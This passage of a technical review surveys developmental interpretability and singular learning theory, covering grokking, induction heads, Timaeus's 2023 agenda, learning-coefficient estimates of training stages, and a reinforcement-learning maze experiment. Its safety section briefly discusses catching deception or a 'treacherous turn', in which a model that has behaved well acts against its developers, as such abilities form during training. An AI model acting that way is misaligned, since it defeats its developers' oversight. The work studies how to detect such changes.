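This equals 1 when c is correct. One value of k isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well. An answer that is off by 8, for example, scores 0.998 with k = 14 but −0.99 with k = 35. The network adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores well on all of them. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance, but removing the other 95% improved it slightly.

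Once they knew the algorithm, they could look for traces of it at earlier checkpoints. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept, which shows how well the algorithm works by itself, and the loss with those five removed, which shows how much the network can do without it. Both losses changed steadily well before accuracy on unseen pairs rose.

Nanda and colleagues divide the run into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs, then builds the circuit while the memorised answers are still in place. In the last phase, weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps shrinking the parameters, removes the memorised answers. Accuracy jumps in this phase, when the network has already learned the general method. Grokking did not occur without this or a similar penalty.

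Unlike the induction heads, this suggested that a sudden change in behaviour could have a gradual cause, which someone with the right measurements could detect in advance. Nanda and colleagues hoped that measures of this kind would help to predict transitions, but they had to reverse-engineer the finished network before they could define the measures. That approach can explain a transition afterwards, but it can't warn of a capability that nobody has seen yet. A warning would require a quantity that one can measure without knowing the circuit. The learning coefficient is such a quantity, at least in principle, because its definition refers only to the loss and the parameters.

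### Other advocates of studying training

Researchers outside SLT were also arguing for studying networks through their training. Saphra's 2023 essay "Interpretability Creationism" compares explaining a trained model without regard to its training to explaining an organism without regard to its evolution. Saphra had been working this way for several years. A 2019 paper by Saphra and Adam Lopez, cited by Biderman and colleagues, showed that a language model's internal representations develop in a characteristic order, with syntax before semantics.

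The comparison with the tailbone suggests that Saphra's main concern was bad explanations of finished networks. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* adds the more modest reason that the origin of a structure is sometimes easier to understand than the structure itself.

These arguments don't require training to have sharp stages. If syntax emerged slowly and overlapped with semantics, the order would still be informative. They also don't need a theory of the loss landscape, because researchers can compare checkpoints, or runs from different random seeds, using whatever test suits the question. The SLT group more ambitiously wanted a general account of why learning should come in stages, and a measurement that would reveal a stage before anyone knew what had changed. Their version is therefore easier to refute. If most important structure turned out to form gradually,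 Saphra's case would be largely unaffected, but the SLT group would lose much of the reason for organising their work around transitions.

Stella Biderman had a practical motive. In 2023 Biderman and others found that a model's intermediate checkpoints are better predictors of what it will have memorised by the end of training than smaller, fully trained models are. Developers can use a result like this to decide whether to change an expensive training run while it is under way.

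AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, was another example. As Nanda and colleagues mention, Thomas McGrath and others had found in 2021 that it picked up many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 steps into training, and rediscovered much of human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. By early 2023, researchers had reported rapid learning in language, arithmetic and chess, and several groups were saving and examining checkpoints, but they had no common theory.

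### How SLT reached alignment researchers

Jesse Hoogland introduced many alignment researchers to SLT in January 2023, with a post called "Neural Networks Generalize Because of This One Weird Trick". The "trick" in the title is singularities. Hoogland presented the argument about generalisation that Murfet and colleagues had made in 2020 to readers who worried about how AI systems would behave in situations unlike their training.

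In June, Carroll published "Distilling Singular Learning Theory", a sequence of posts for readers without the mathematical background. It draws on the thesis, beginning with the learning coefficient and ending with phase transitions in small networks. The first summit on SLT and alignment took place the same month. Hoogland, Murfet and others published the founding post in July to mark the summit's completion. The post describes the agenda as having grown out of a meeting of the SLT and alignment communities.

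*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the approach grew out of the mechanistic interpretability community. This is a fair description of where its questions came from, since circuits and the idea that separate networks might share them came from interpretability. But the mathematics came from Watanabe by way of Melbourne, and some of the people came from Melbourne too.

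Other theories were available, and the idea that networks learn in steps was already decades old. Chen and colleagues trace it to work from 1989 on linear networks. Later research showed that these networks learn the patterns in their data from strongest to weakest. The loss stays level for a while, drops, and levels off again, because gradient descent moves slowly near points where the slope is almost zero and speeds up as it leaves them. Olsson and colleagues admired the same research and thought that the independent paths it described through a linear network might be a simple version of circuits.

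According to Chen and colleagues, people studying linear networks generally defined complexity ad hoc, in a way that depended on the data. An earlier attempt at a broader theory borrowed the competition between energy and entropy from physics, but it relied on the bowl-shaped approximation, which fails for neural networks. SLT kept the competition and replaced the approximation. It also gave "phase transition" an exact meaning, whereas the status of the transitions that Olsson and others had observed in training remained unclear.

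Transitions also interested alignment researchers because dangerous capabilities might appear during them. Another motive, according to the 2024 review, is to learn whether patterns that matter for safety recur across networks, and how deeply training embeds a capability such as deception. A deeply embedded capability might survive later attempts to train it away.

When the founding post appeared, much of this was still a hope. Lau and colleagues did not publish their estimator for the local learning coefficient until August 2023, and Chen and colleagues published their comparison of Bayesian transitions with those in training that October.

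## What did the 2023 agenda propose to do?

In July 2023 Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden proposed to find the moments in training when a network's structure changes, and to explain the finished network by explaining those changes one at a time. They had little evidence that this would work. In the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet said the proposal had been quite speculative, because so many questions were open about whether Bayesian learning had much to do with ordinary training.

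Hoogland and colleagues' working hypothesis was that enough of a network forms in phase transitions to make transitions a sensible way of organising interpretability, though they did not think everything forms this way. Checking the hypothesis was one of their immediate priorities.

### Why phase transitions?

The simplest reason was that transitions exist. Besides induction heads and AlphaZero's chess concepts, Hoogland and colleagues pointed to the toy model that Chen and colleagues later analysed, and to a 2023 paper by Eric Michaud and others. That paper modelled a smooth loss curve as the sum of many small jumps, one for each skill. Neel Nanda had conjectured that phase changes are everywhere. But people had noticed most of these examples because they were abrupt, so the examples show that some structure forms suddenly, but not how much.

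Hoogland and colleagues also expected transitions to be easy to find. When a magnet cools through its critical temperature, which physicists call a second-order transition, its response to a small outside field grows without limit and its atoms line up across the whole material. In a network, the counterparts would be a sharp change in some measurable quantity and the appearance of a new circuit. SLT supplied two such quantities: the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation, which measures how much the loss on individual examples varies across the posterior. The researchers admitted they didn't know how to devise more fine-grained ones.

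Finally, they hoped that transitions would be similar across networks. Near a second-order phase transition, very different materials can behave identically, and physicists group such materials into universality classes. Something similar might explain why separately trained networks develop the same circuits.

The transitions in SLT are first-order, as one of the team wrote in the comments on Timaeus's launch announcement. They are more like water boiling than a magnet cooling, which is a second-order transition. A first-order transition should still be easy to spot, since some quantity changes abruptly, but universality classes belong to second-order transitions. The physics therefore supports the hope of universality less than the founding post might suggest.

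The agenda acknowledged another problem: a training run is like a single particle, and physics has no notion of a phase transition for one particle. It still conjectured that most of what people call phase transitions in training are transitions in SLT's sense, because the geometry of the loss landscape shapes both kinds. The comments on the launch announcement give a testable version of this conjecture. A run goes through a transition if it lingers under the influence of one critical point, where the loss has zero slope in every direction, and then comes under the influence of another with lower loss. With enough data, a Bayesian transition between the same two points should exist if the later one has the higher learning coefficient. Researchers can check this condition by estimating both coefficients.

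### How many transitions should there be?

The plan can work only if transitions account for most of what matters in a network and are few enough for people to study. Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways these assumptions could be false, which they called the "Axes of Failure".

Transitions could be too rare, with a few large structures such as induction heads forming abruptly and almost everything else forming gradually. They could be too frequent, happening constantly somewhere in the weights, with no good way to pick out the important ones. They could be too large, each involving most of the model, so researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network every time. Or the structures they produce could be too isolated from one another to add up to an understanding of the final model.

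The 2023 agenda mainly cited evidence that learning can use very few directions in parameter space. In some experiments, networks performed very well even when training was restricted to a tiny number of directions. Another finding was that a classifier with k categories tends to learn within a slowly changing space of k dimensions. For a network that sorts images into ten categories, that would be ten directions out of perhaps millions. This support is weaker than it looks, because a circuit is made of components, and moving in a single direction can change every weight in the network slightly. Learning in few directions therefore doesn't imply that few components are involved. Pruning is more relevant evidence, since it removes many of a network's weights with little harm to performance.

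For isolation, the authors drew an analogy with the Curry–Howard correspondence in logic, which matches programs with proofs. In a simple enough programming language, a program is a record of how to build it from basic pieces by fixed rules. The authors hoped to read a network's sequence of transitions as a similar record, with each transition acting as a rule. But a program in such a language contains only what the rules put there, whereas a network may also learn things gradually or lose what an earlier transition built.

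None of the four axes had a threshold, so it is unclear whether transitions would be too infrequent if half of a network's circuits formed in them. Nobody could calculate that share without a complete list of the circuits, which interpretability researchers are still far from producing. Size is easier to test, because one can see how much of the network each transition involves.

Some comments on Timaeus's launch announcement raised the worry that transition detectors would fire all the time. Timaeus replied that transitions probably come in a range of sizes. The easiest to see change how the whole network computes, as the onset of in-context learning does. Smaller ones, such as a few features coming to share the same neurons, would take more computation or better tools to detect, so researchers were unlikely to be overwhelmed by them. Timaeus conceded that the agenda could still fail if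 there were a wide gap between the large transitions and the small ones, and everything that matters for alignment happened in the small ones.

### Detecting, locating and interpreting

The 2023 agenda proposed to detect when a structural change happens, locate it in a subset of the weights, and place it among the structures the network already has.

1. Track the training loss, the loss on unseen data, the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation, and save checkpoints around any transition.
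2. Sort the weights at each transition into state variables, control variables and irrelevant variables.
3. Apply the methods of mechanistic interpretability at those checkpoints.
4. Compare the results with the structures in the finished network.

The terms in step 2 belong to catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps, founded by René Thom. A simple example is a ball resting in a landscape whose height at position x is x⁴ − 2x² + bx. The position x is the state variable and b is the control variable. When b is 0, there are valleys at x = −1 and x = 1. If the ball starts in the right-hand valley and b slowly increases, the valley gets shallower and drifts left until it vanishes at b ≈ 1.54. The ball then rolls from x ≈ 0.58 to the other valley at x ≈ −1.15, so a smooth change in the control variable has produced a jump in the state variable.

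In a network, the state variables would be the weights that reorganise during a transition, and the control variables would be the weights whose slow drift triggers it. If researchers could sort weights this way, they could describe a change in a model with millions of weights as an event that involves only a few of them and has an identifiable cause.

### The procedure applied to an induction head

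In a small language model with two layers of attention heads and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, the loss curve has a bump where the induction heads form, so the change is easy to detect. The learning coefficient should change there too, because the model now uses weights that could once vary freely, and disturbing them raises the loss. An analyst would choose one checkpoint from before the change and one from after.

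Locating the change is harder, because nearly every weight moves a little between any two checkpoints. Ideally, the analysis would identify the weights that make the earlier of the two heads attend to the previous token and the weights that make the later one match and copy. A learning coefficient for the whole network is a single number, so it can't show which weights are involved. The team had no suitable measure in 2023, but Wang, Hoogland and colleagues adapted the coefficient to individual heads in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025).

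One guess is that the earlier head's weights would act as control variables and the later head's weights as state variables. The later head has nothing to match against until the earlier head reliably marks each position with the previous token, and the later head's weights reorganise once those marks are there.

To interpret the change, the analyst feeds both checkpoints a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. On the first pass, no model can average a loss below about 8.5 nats, because the tokens are random. On the second pass, only the later checkpoint should improve, and by a lot. If removing the two heads takes that advantage away, they are probably responsible for it. The analyst then works out how the circuit relates to what the model had already learned, such as common short phrases, and whether it is still there at the end of training.

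When the team examined this bump, they found two stages. Previous-token heads began to form in the first, and the rest of the circuit was completed in the second, according to a reply in the comments on Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*. That order fits the guess about control variables. But the estimated complexity fell during the first stage, and the team couldn't yet explain in what way the model was becoming simpler.

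The example is easier than any case that would matter for safety, because Olsson and colleagues had already described the circuit and the analyst knows to try repeated random tokens. If an unfamiliar structure formed, the procedure might show when and perhaps where it formed, but the analyst would still have to think of the right test.

### First projects and timetable

The plan had two phases, the first of which was six months of "sanity checks". Researchers would assemble a library of known transitions and analyse each with existing tools, starting with the toy model of superposition and induction heads. They would then study a range of models, from vision to code, known to contain circuits. In the second phase, they would develop new measures that gave more detail about what had formed.

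Part of the first phase was simply to watch how behaviour changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, much as Saphra recommended. Hoogland explained in a comment that this would test whether transitions existed in the way the researchers expected.

The team asked donors to pay for the first phase through Manifund, a website for funding projects. The founding post had promised a clear idea of whether the approach "has legs". The team was more confident in its request to donors. It expected to have enough evidence within six months to confirm that the programme was viable, and expected the programme to yield concrete new alignment techniques within two years, by about mid-2025.

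A library of known transitions is useful for testing whether a detector works, but it is a poor guide to how common transitions are, because it contains only cases that somebody has already noticed. To find out how common they are, researchers would have to take a network without knowing whether it had any transitions, list its important structures by some independent method, and check how each had formed.

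Timaeus gave its promised verdict in February 2024. It now expected enough important structure to form in discrete stages for developmental interpretability to be viable. It had studied the toy model, deep linear networks and two small transformers. In a closing report on Manifund, the team called the project a major success and noted that the sorting into state and control variables remained to be done. Timaeus also left it to the next generation of tools to locate circuits, identify what they mean and work out how they connect. The verdict therefore rested mostly on detecting transitions. It had some bearing on whether transitions are too infrequent, but judging whether they are too large or too isolated depended on the steps still to come.

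### The safety case

When Gietelink Oldenziel first asked whether SLT could help with alignment, Murfet said no. Murfet told AXRP that the gap between the theory and the problem had looked too big. Taking the problem more seriously changed Murfet's mind, as did seeing that SLT's account of learning in phases might help explain how networks acquire structure.

Many alignment proposals assume that someone will be able to look inside a model. Hoogland and colleagues gave the examples of checking whether a model works out an answer and then obscures it, which concepts it uses when planning, and whether it can tell training from deployment. Testing inputs and outputs is generally not enough to settle such questions. Hoogland and van Wingerden added that pinning down a model's behaviour would take an astronomical number of inputs, and that one might not want to try some of them, such as an input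 that sets off a "treacherous turn". In a treacherous turn, a system that has behaved well starts to act against its developers.

Researchers can measure the loss landscape throughout training, without waiting for the model to misbehave. This timing matters because a model needs certain abilities before it can conceal anything, such as knowing that people are examining it and planning around that. If those abilities or the unwanted aims form in detectable transitions, developers might catch them before the model can hide them. Ideally, under the 2023 agenda, people could intervene to prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities such as deceptiveness from forming, or abort the training run.

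A less ambitious benefit was that knowing when and where a model changed during training would reduce the work of safety evaluation, even if nobody could yet interpret the changes. A thorough evaluation may be impractical to run on a thousand checkpoints but feasible on the dozen where something has changed.

Hoogland and van Wingerden thought that most of the risk came from sudden, undesired changes, either during training or while a finished model responds to a particular input. Comparing checkpoints can directly reveal only the changes during training, because a finished model's parameters stay fixed while it runs. At best, the comparison could also reveal the formation, during training, of whatever makes a later treacherous turn possible.

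A tool that shows how abilities form could also help people who want to produce them. In its proposal on Manifund, the team judged this risk quite low for the next year, was less confident about the longer term, and asked for money for a fellowship to assess it. In the AXRP interview, Murfet thought the danger depended on whether AI progress would otherwise stall. More theory does little extra harm if scaling up existing methods is enough to reach dangerous systems, but if further progress requires some deep insight, SLT might supply it. Murfet thought progress so far had required essentially no theory.

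### If dangerous structure forms gradually

A reader of Hoogland and van Wingerden's post asked why dangerous capabilities should appear in discrete transitions. In grokking, the general solution seems to strengthen continuously, and it is hard to say when the network has "implemented" it. The reply was that some dangerous capabilities may appear gradually, but those that appear suddenly are more dangerous because nobody can anticipate them. Also, part of a network can strengthen at a constant rate while its effect on the whole computation grows unevenly.

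The two-parameter model y = a·b·x illustrates this last point. Suppose the true slope is 6 and training starts from a = b = 0.01. Each parameter's growth rate depends on the size of the other, so both grow slowly at first. With very small steps, the product ab takes twice as long to reach 10% of its target as to go from 10% to 90%. The loss stays nearly level and then drops, although both parameters grow smoothly. Gradual growth and a departure from the critical point at the origin are both correct descriptions of this.

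Another reader suspected that induction heads form roughly this way, from several components that improve together, and doubted that this was a phase transition in the physicist's sense. The team agreed that simple cases of this kind count as transitions in training. They said it was not yet established whether a Bayesian transition lies behind such a change in a realistic network.

That answer keeps the word "transition" but doesn't save the safety argument. Wentworth's case for focusing on sudden changes assumed that people would notice gradual ones. Grokking is a counterexample, because the circuit grew steadily while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. A dangerous structure could likewise form gradually before anyone noticed it.

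Timaeus reported in its February 2024 update that the transitions it had found were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, and began calling them "developmental stages". This helps with the objection, since a method that finds slow changes can catch more changes. But the danger of sudden change is then no longer a sufficient reason to look for these changes in particular. Kosoy would have put generalisation at the centre instead because, whether a model acquires its values suddenly or gradually, developers need to know when the behaviour they train will carry over to new situations.

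### If there is no distinct signal

Hoogland and van Wingerden expected most transitions in larger models to be "hidden", meaning they would barely affect the loss or other routine measurements. The loss is an average over many thousands of small tasks, so a circuit that helps with only one of them hardly changes it.

The learning coefficient might show a new circuit more clearly than the loss does. Suppose the circuit improves predictions by 1 nat on one token in 10,000. The average loss then falls by 0.0001, which would be hard to see on a curve near 3. With a million examples, this lowers the loss term in the free energy formula by 100. Since log n is about 13.8, a Bayesian learner would still favor the circuit if it raised the coefficient by up to about 7. If the coefficient started at 360, a rise of 7 would be a 2% change, compared with 0.003% for the loss. That change would be visible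 only if the estimates weren't too noisy, and Hoogland and van Wingerden warned that the estimator was finicky.

A deeper problem is that the coefficient depends only on the loss. If a model has learned to behave badly in situations that never occur in the data used for the estimate, that behaviour doesn't affect the loss. Structures that support it might still show up if they also do something useful on ordinary text. An unchanged coefficient doesn't rule out bad behaviour either, because Hoogland and van Wingerden noted that two different models can have the same coefficient. They were already working on measures that would give more than a single number.

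A commenter asked whether the coefficient could reveal capabilities that no existing benchmark covers. That would be the real test, but the commenter noted that such capabilities tend to appear in very expensive models, and that the available models differ too much in size to show where the change happens. The team replied that they were interested in changes during a single training run, for which the main extra requirement is storing checkpoints. They would still have to train large models themselves or find a laboratory willing to collaborate.

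### If people recognise it only in hindsight

Commenting on the post by Hoogland and colleagues, Mikhail Samin asked whether researchers would be able to look at a network before it groks and see the algorithm it was going to learn. Samin suspected that much of the process happens before the algorithm is accurate enough to affect performance. Murfet found this reasonable and replied that loss and accuracy are lagging indicators. In the toy model, the learning coefficient had given an earlier sign that a transition was under way, but Murfet said it was unclear whether that was early enough to catch a structure as it started to form. Murfet guessed that researchers could learn what they needed from the transition itself, without going back to follow the structure's formation step by step.

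A late warning can still help during training, because a developer who has kept checkpoints can return to one from before the change and lose only the computation done since. But the developer has to know that the change was bad. Nanda and colleagues had a known algorithm to look for, but the founding post had no worked example for deception. A developer whose detector flagged forty unexplained transitions in one run would have to either investigate them all, which might take longer than the training, or leave some unexamined.

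## Does structure form in identifiable stages?

In the small networks studied most closely, training divides into stages, and most of these recur when the same kind of network is retrained from a different random initialization. It is much less certain that degeneracy causes the stages, and very little of the evidence comes from large models.

### Plateaus in a toy model

The clearest stages appear in the toy model that compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs them. Chen and colleagues proved that solutions shaped like regular polygons are critical points of its loss, and they listed 18 families of critical points with the loss at each. They could therefore compare the loss at each pause in training with values derived mathematically rather than read off the training curves.

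One set of training runs began near a four-sided solution, chosen because it leads training through several poor solutions early on. Another 400 runs began at settings drawn from the Bayesian posterior for 100 examples. Both sets were trained on 1,000 examples. In both, the loss stayed level, dropped quickly and levelled off again, at values that matched the list. The estimated learning coefficient rose in steps as the loss dropped.

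In one of these steps, the network moves from the pentagon solution, which always outputs 0 for the sixth number, to a solution that outputs that number's average value, 1/12. The loss falls from 0.06874 to 0.06180. The change also fixes the values of two weights and a bias that could vary before. Each of the three adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, which rises from 7 to 8.5.

Training differs from the Bayesian posterior here. The hexagon also has a coefficient of 8.5, but its loss is only 0.04819, so leaving aside the constant terms, a Bayesian learner would prefer it to the average-guessing solution at every sample size. Some training runs still went to the average-guessing solution, and Chen and colleagues recorded none that later moved from it to the hexagon.

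Much like the 2023 agenda, they still proposed that Bayesian transitions underlie those in training, and called this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It requires only that the two solutions involved swap places in the posterior's ranking, so a third solution can outrank both. They found that the hypothesis probably holds for all but two of the transitions they saw, and the calculation was inconclusive for those two. The estimator was less reliable than the staircases might suggest, since it gave impossible negative values at the most degenerate solutions, though it still ranked the solutions correctly.

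### From "phase transition" to "stage"

The toy model spends most of its training on plateaus, with short transitions between them. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe almost the reverse in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the journal version of their 2024 study. In their transformers, the LLC rises or falls for most of training and pauses only briefly. They call each period of change a developmental stage and use the pauses as boundaries.

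Calling a period of training a "stage" is a weaker claim than calling it a "phase transition", because a stage is just the stretch of training between two pauses in a measured curve. The longest stage in this study lasts 194,000 of the 500,000 steps. Researchers need other measurements to determine whether anything interesting happens during a stage.

### Ten stages in two transformers

The study, which first appeared in February 2024 as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, remains the most detailed test of the claim that structure forms in stages. It covers two models, one of which is the three-million-parameter language model, trained for 50,000 steps on the Pile, a public collection of text.

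The other is a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learns to do linear regression. Each sequence it reads is a list of pairs (x, y), where y is t·x plus some noise and t is a hidden value that changes from sequence to sequence. If t is 3, the model might see the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and then have to answer 12 for x = 4. (In the experiment, x and t are short lists of numbers.) Statisticians know the best possible answers, so the model's performance is easy to judge.

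Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC of both models at checkpoints throughout training, used the pauses in the estimate to divide training into stages, and then searched each stage for changes in behaviour and structure.

| Model | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position; learns common short phrases |
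| Language | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| Language | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best guess without context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the earlier pairs |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; some weights collapse to zero |
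| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same, with the collapse spreading to earlier layers |
| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None |

Some of these changes occur close to a stage boundary. To test whether the language model used word order, Hoogland and colleagues erased its information about position. This made no noticeable difference until step 900, but from then on it worsened the model's performance. At about the same step, the model's predictions were also closest to simple token-pair frequencies, only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible score. After that, the model became much better at completing common strings of three or four tokens, such as "Python", which is four tokens in its small vocabulary.

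Other changes continue across stage boundaries. The heads that later form the induction circuit start to connect with each other between steps 900 and 6,500, before their attention or the model's output measurably changes. The heads that attend to the previous token keep strengthening through the next two stages. In the regression model, the parameters that encode the inputs begin to collapse into fewer dimensions well before step 40,000. A given structure therefore need not start or finish forming at a boundary, which marks only a pause in the total LLC.

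Two stages have no interpretation. In the language model, the uninterpreted stage covers two thirds of the training steps and lowers the loss by 0.34 nats, nearly twice as much as the stage in which previous-token heads first become prominent. The model was clearly learning something during this stage, but none of the team's measures detected it.

The three stages in which the LLC falls are only partly understood. In the regression model, many of the weights that rescale the network's internal values go to zero. Whatever such a weight multiplies then has no effect, which makes the network more degenerate. If each parameter freed in this way lowers the LLC by 1/2, and the LLC estimates are accurate, the fall of 44.1 would require about 88 freed parameters. Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that the smaller fall in the language model may be related to how the heads interact.

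Hoogland and colleagues identified the stage boundaries first and then looked for changes near them, using measures suited to each model. Some of these matches could be due to chance, because with enough measures, at least one will change near any boundary. Testing randomly placed boundaries the same way would have shown how many matches to expect by chance.

### How researchers choose a boundary

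To find the pauses, Hoogland and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the LLC estimates and calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step. The logarithm compensates for the slower pace of change late in training. They place a boundary wherever the slope is zero. If the curve flattens but its slope doesn't reach zero, they place a boundary at the locally flattest point, provided the slope there is below a set tolerance.

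Four of the boundaries in the table are true peaks or troughs in the LLC, so they don't depend on that tolerance. They fall at steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model, and at 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression model. The other four lie between two rises or two falls. A stricter tolerance could remove them, merging the stages on either side, and a looser one could create more. Hoogland and colleagues say that checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the choice of whether to use a logarithm also matter. Once researchers fix these settings, the procedure requires no further judgement.

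The boundary at step 900 is one of the four that depend on the tolerance, but the tests of word order and token pairs support it independently. The boundary at step 126,000 in the regression model has less independent support, because the changes before and after it are much the same.

A one-layer language model gives a further reason not to put much weight on the number of stages. It also stops relying on the current token alone at step 900, where its LLC curve also has a boundary. But its LLC rises, then falls between steps 400 and 900, which adds an earlier boundary. Two models can thus acquire the same abilities at the same time and still have different numbers of stages.

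Noise in the LLC estimates is another limitation. In the regression model, repeated estimates differ by about 4.2 (one standard deviation, averaged over training), more than the whole rise of 3.56 in the final stage. The noise matters less when comparing checkpoints, because Hoogland and colleagues use the same sequence of random numbers at each one, so some of the error cancels. They also checked that using fresh random numbers each time doesn't change the overall shape of the curve. They draw no conclusions about possible further stages after step 17,000 in the language model, because the late estimates are too noisy.

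### Do the stages recur?

The best way to address worries about noise and tolerance is to train the model again. Hoogland and colleagues trained each model five times, with different starting parameters and data order each time. The first four stages of the language model appeared in all five runs, including the stage in which the LLC falls slightly. Noise would be unlikely to produce a dip in the same place every time. In three of the runs, the long final stage split into further stages. All five stages of the regression model appeared in every run, with very little variation.

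These runs share an architecture, data source and training settings, so they show only that the stages don't depend on the random initialization.

### What a smooth loss curve can hide

In the regression model, the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss, but those at 126,000 and 320,000 are not. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the loss falls by just 0.12, which looks like slow improvement at the task. Over the same period, the LLC falls by more than 56, many weights go to zero, and the model gets worse at handling unusually large inputs. This last change barely affects the loss because such inputs almost never occur in training.

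Another measure would put the boundaries elsewhere. Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the curvature of the loss landscape in this model, which showed only one of the four boundaries. Curvature began to fall at around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and began to rise again at around step 120,000, before the LLC had finished falling. Their measures of curvature depend mostly on the steepest directions, whereas degeneracy is about the flattest ones. SLT gives a reason to prefer the LLC, but evidence that its boundaries are better has to come from matching changes in behaviour and structure.

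The earlier version of the study used a second method. According to *stagewise development in neural networks*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the researchers recorded a model's outputs at each checkpoint and traced their path using principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing many dimensions to a few. Such paths need careful interpretation because even a random walk produces smooth, regular curves under this analysis. The journal version defines its stages by the LLC alone.

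Changes can also fail to show up in the LLC. While the regression model is learning to use the first few pairs in a sequence, it temporarily gets worse at using the later ones. At about step 23,000 it stops improving on later pairs, though it continues to improve on early pairs for the rest of training. The method finds no boundary between steps 1,000 and 40,000, so it treats all of this as one stage. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to stand out in a single number for the whole network. Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC separately for each attention head of a two-layer model, which let them follow the heads as they progressively took on different roles.

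### A solution that forms and then fades

A stage can also end with the network losing something it has learned. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* reports an example in transformers trained on artificial data that they could handle either by learning from examples in the context or by memorising. The ability to learn from context often emerges in these models and later disappears.

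Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a case in which they could write down both solutions exactly. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on the same kind of regression task, with 16 pairs in each sequence, but drew the hidden rules from a fixed list of M rules. M ranged from 1 to 32,768 across models, and one additional model had an unlimited supply of new rules instead of a fixed list.

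A network can solve this task in a general way, called ridge regression, that works for any rule. If x is a single number, ridge regression estimates the rule as

Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

where σ² is the amount of noise, here 0.125. For the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), this gives 15/5.125, or about 2.93, close to the true value of 3.

Alternatively, the network can memorise the list and work out which rule on it fits best. The ideal version averages the M rules, giving each a weight of exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the sum of that rule's squared errors on the pairs so far. At this noise level, a rule whose E is larger by 1 gets less than 2% as much weight. If the list contained only 2.5 and −1, a network that had memorised it would answer the same two pairs as if the rule were 2.5. This works very well when every test uses one of those two rules, but gives wrong answers for a new rule such as 3.

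For mid-range values of M, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved towards the memorised solution. Their loss on new rules fell and later rose. Carroll and colleagues recorded every model's answers to 512 test sequences at every checkpoint and reduced these to two dimensions. The analysis used no information about the two ideal solutions, but one of its axes roughly separates them. The paths of the mid-range models bend towards ridge regression on the way to memorisation. The two dimensions account for only 27.5% of the variation in the answers, so they leave out much of what the models did.

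The free energy formula offers an explanation. Ridge regression is the same procedure however long the list is, but memorising requires the network to store M rules of eight numbers each. Memorising always gives the lower loss when the list is finite, but its advantage shrinks as M grows, because a long enough list covers the possible rules well. A network should therefore adopt ridge regression, the simpler solution, first and keep it for longer when M is larger. Carroll and colleagues tested this account by estimating the LLC of the competing solutions, and report that the results support it.

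The final checkpoint of a mid-range model would give little reason to suspect that it had once generalised to new rules.

### Phases in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, not from correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to this setting. It replaces the loss with the regret, which is the difference between the reward the agent can expect and the best it could expect. The proof requires that no possible sequence of events earns more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This holds, for example, when the agent's actions have no random effects and its network can represent an optimal policy.

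They tested the theory on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was in a random cell. There are only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the team could calculate the regret exactly.

In a typical run, the mouse first learned to move up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if possible. Finally it went straight to the cheese. If training had stopped at about checkpoint 2,000, the mouse would have headed for the corner, although its designers might have intended it to look for cheese.

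This experiment avoids a weakness of the transformer study, because Elliott and colleagues identified the phases by what the mouse did. They assigned a checkpoint to a phase if its policy was close enough to an idealised version of that phase's behaviour, and found that modest changes to the cutoff made little difference. They then measured the LLC, which across 25 runs averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. The LLC rose quickly at each change of phase, while the regret dropped.

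The 25 runs all used the settings that most often produced both changes of phase. A wider set of experiments varied how often the cheese was in a random cell and how much the reward shrank with each step the mouse took, with 14 or 15 runs at each of 12 settings. The same network could reach the same final behaviour through different phases, depending on these settings. When the reward shrank by only 1% per step and the cheese was usually in a random cell, the mouse skipped the middle phase and went straight from moving randomly up and left to seeking the cheese.

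### Evidence from larger models

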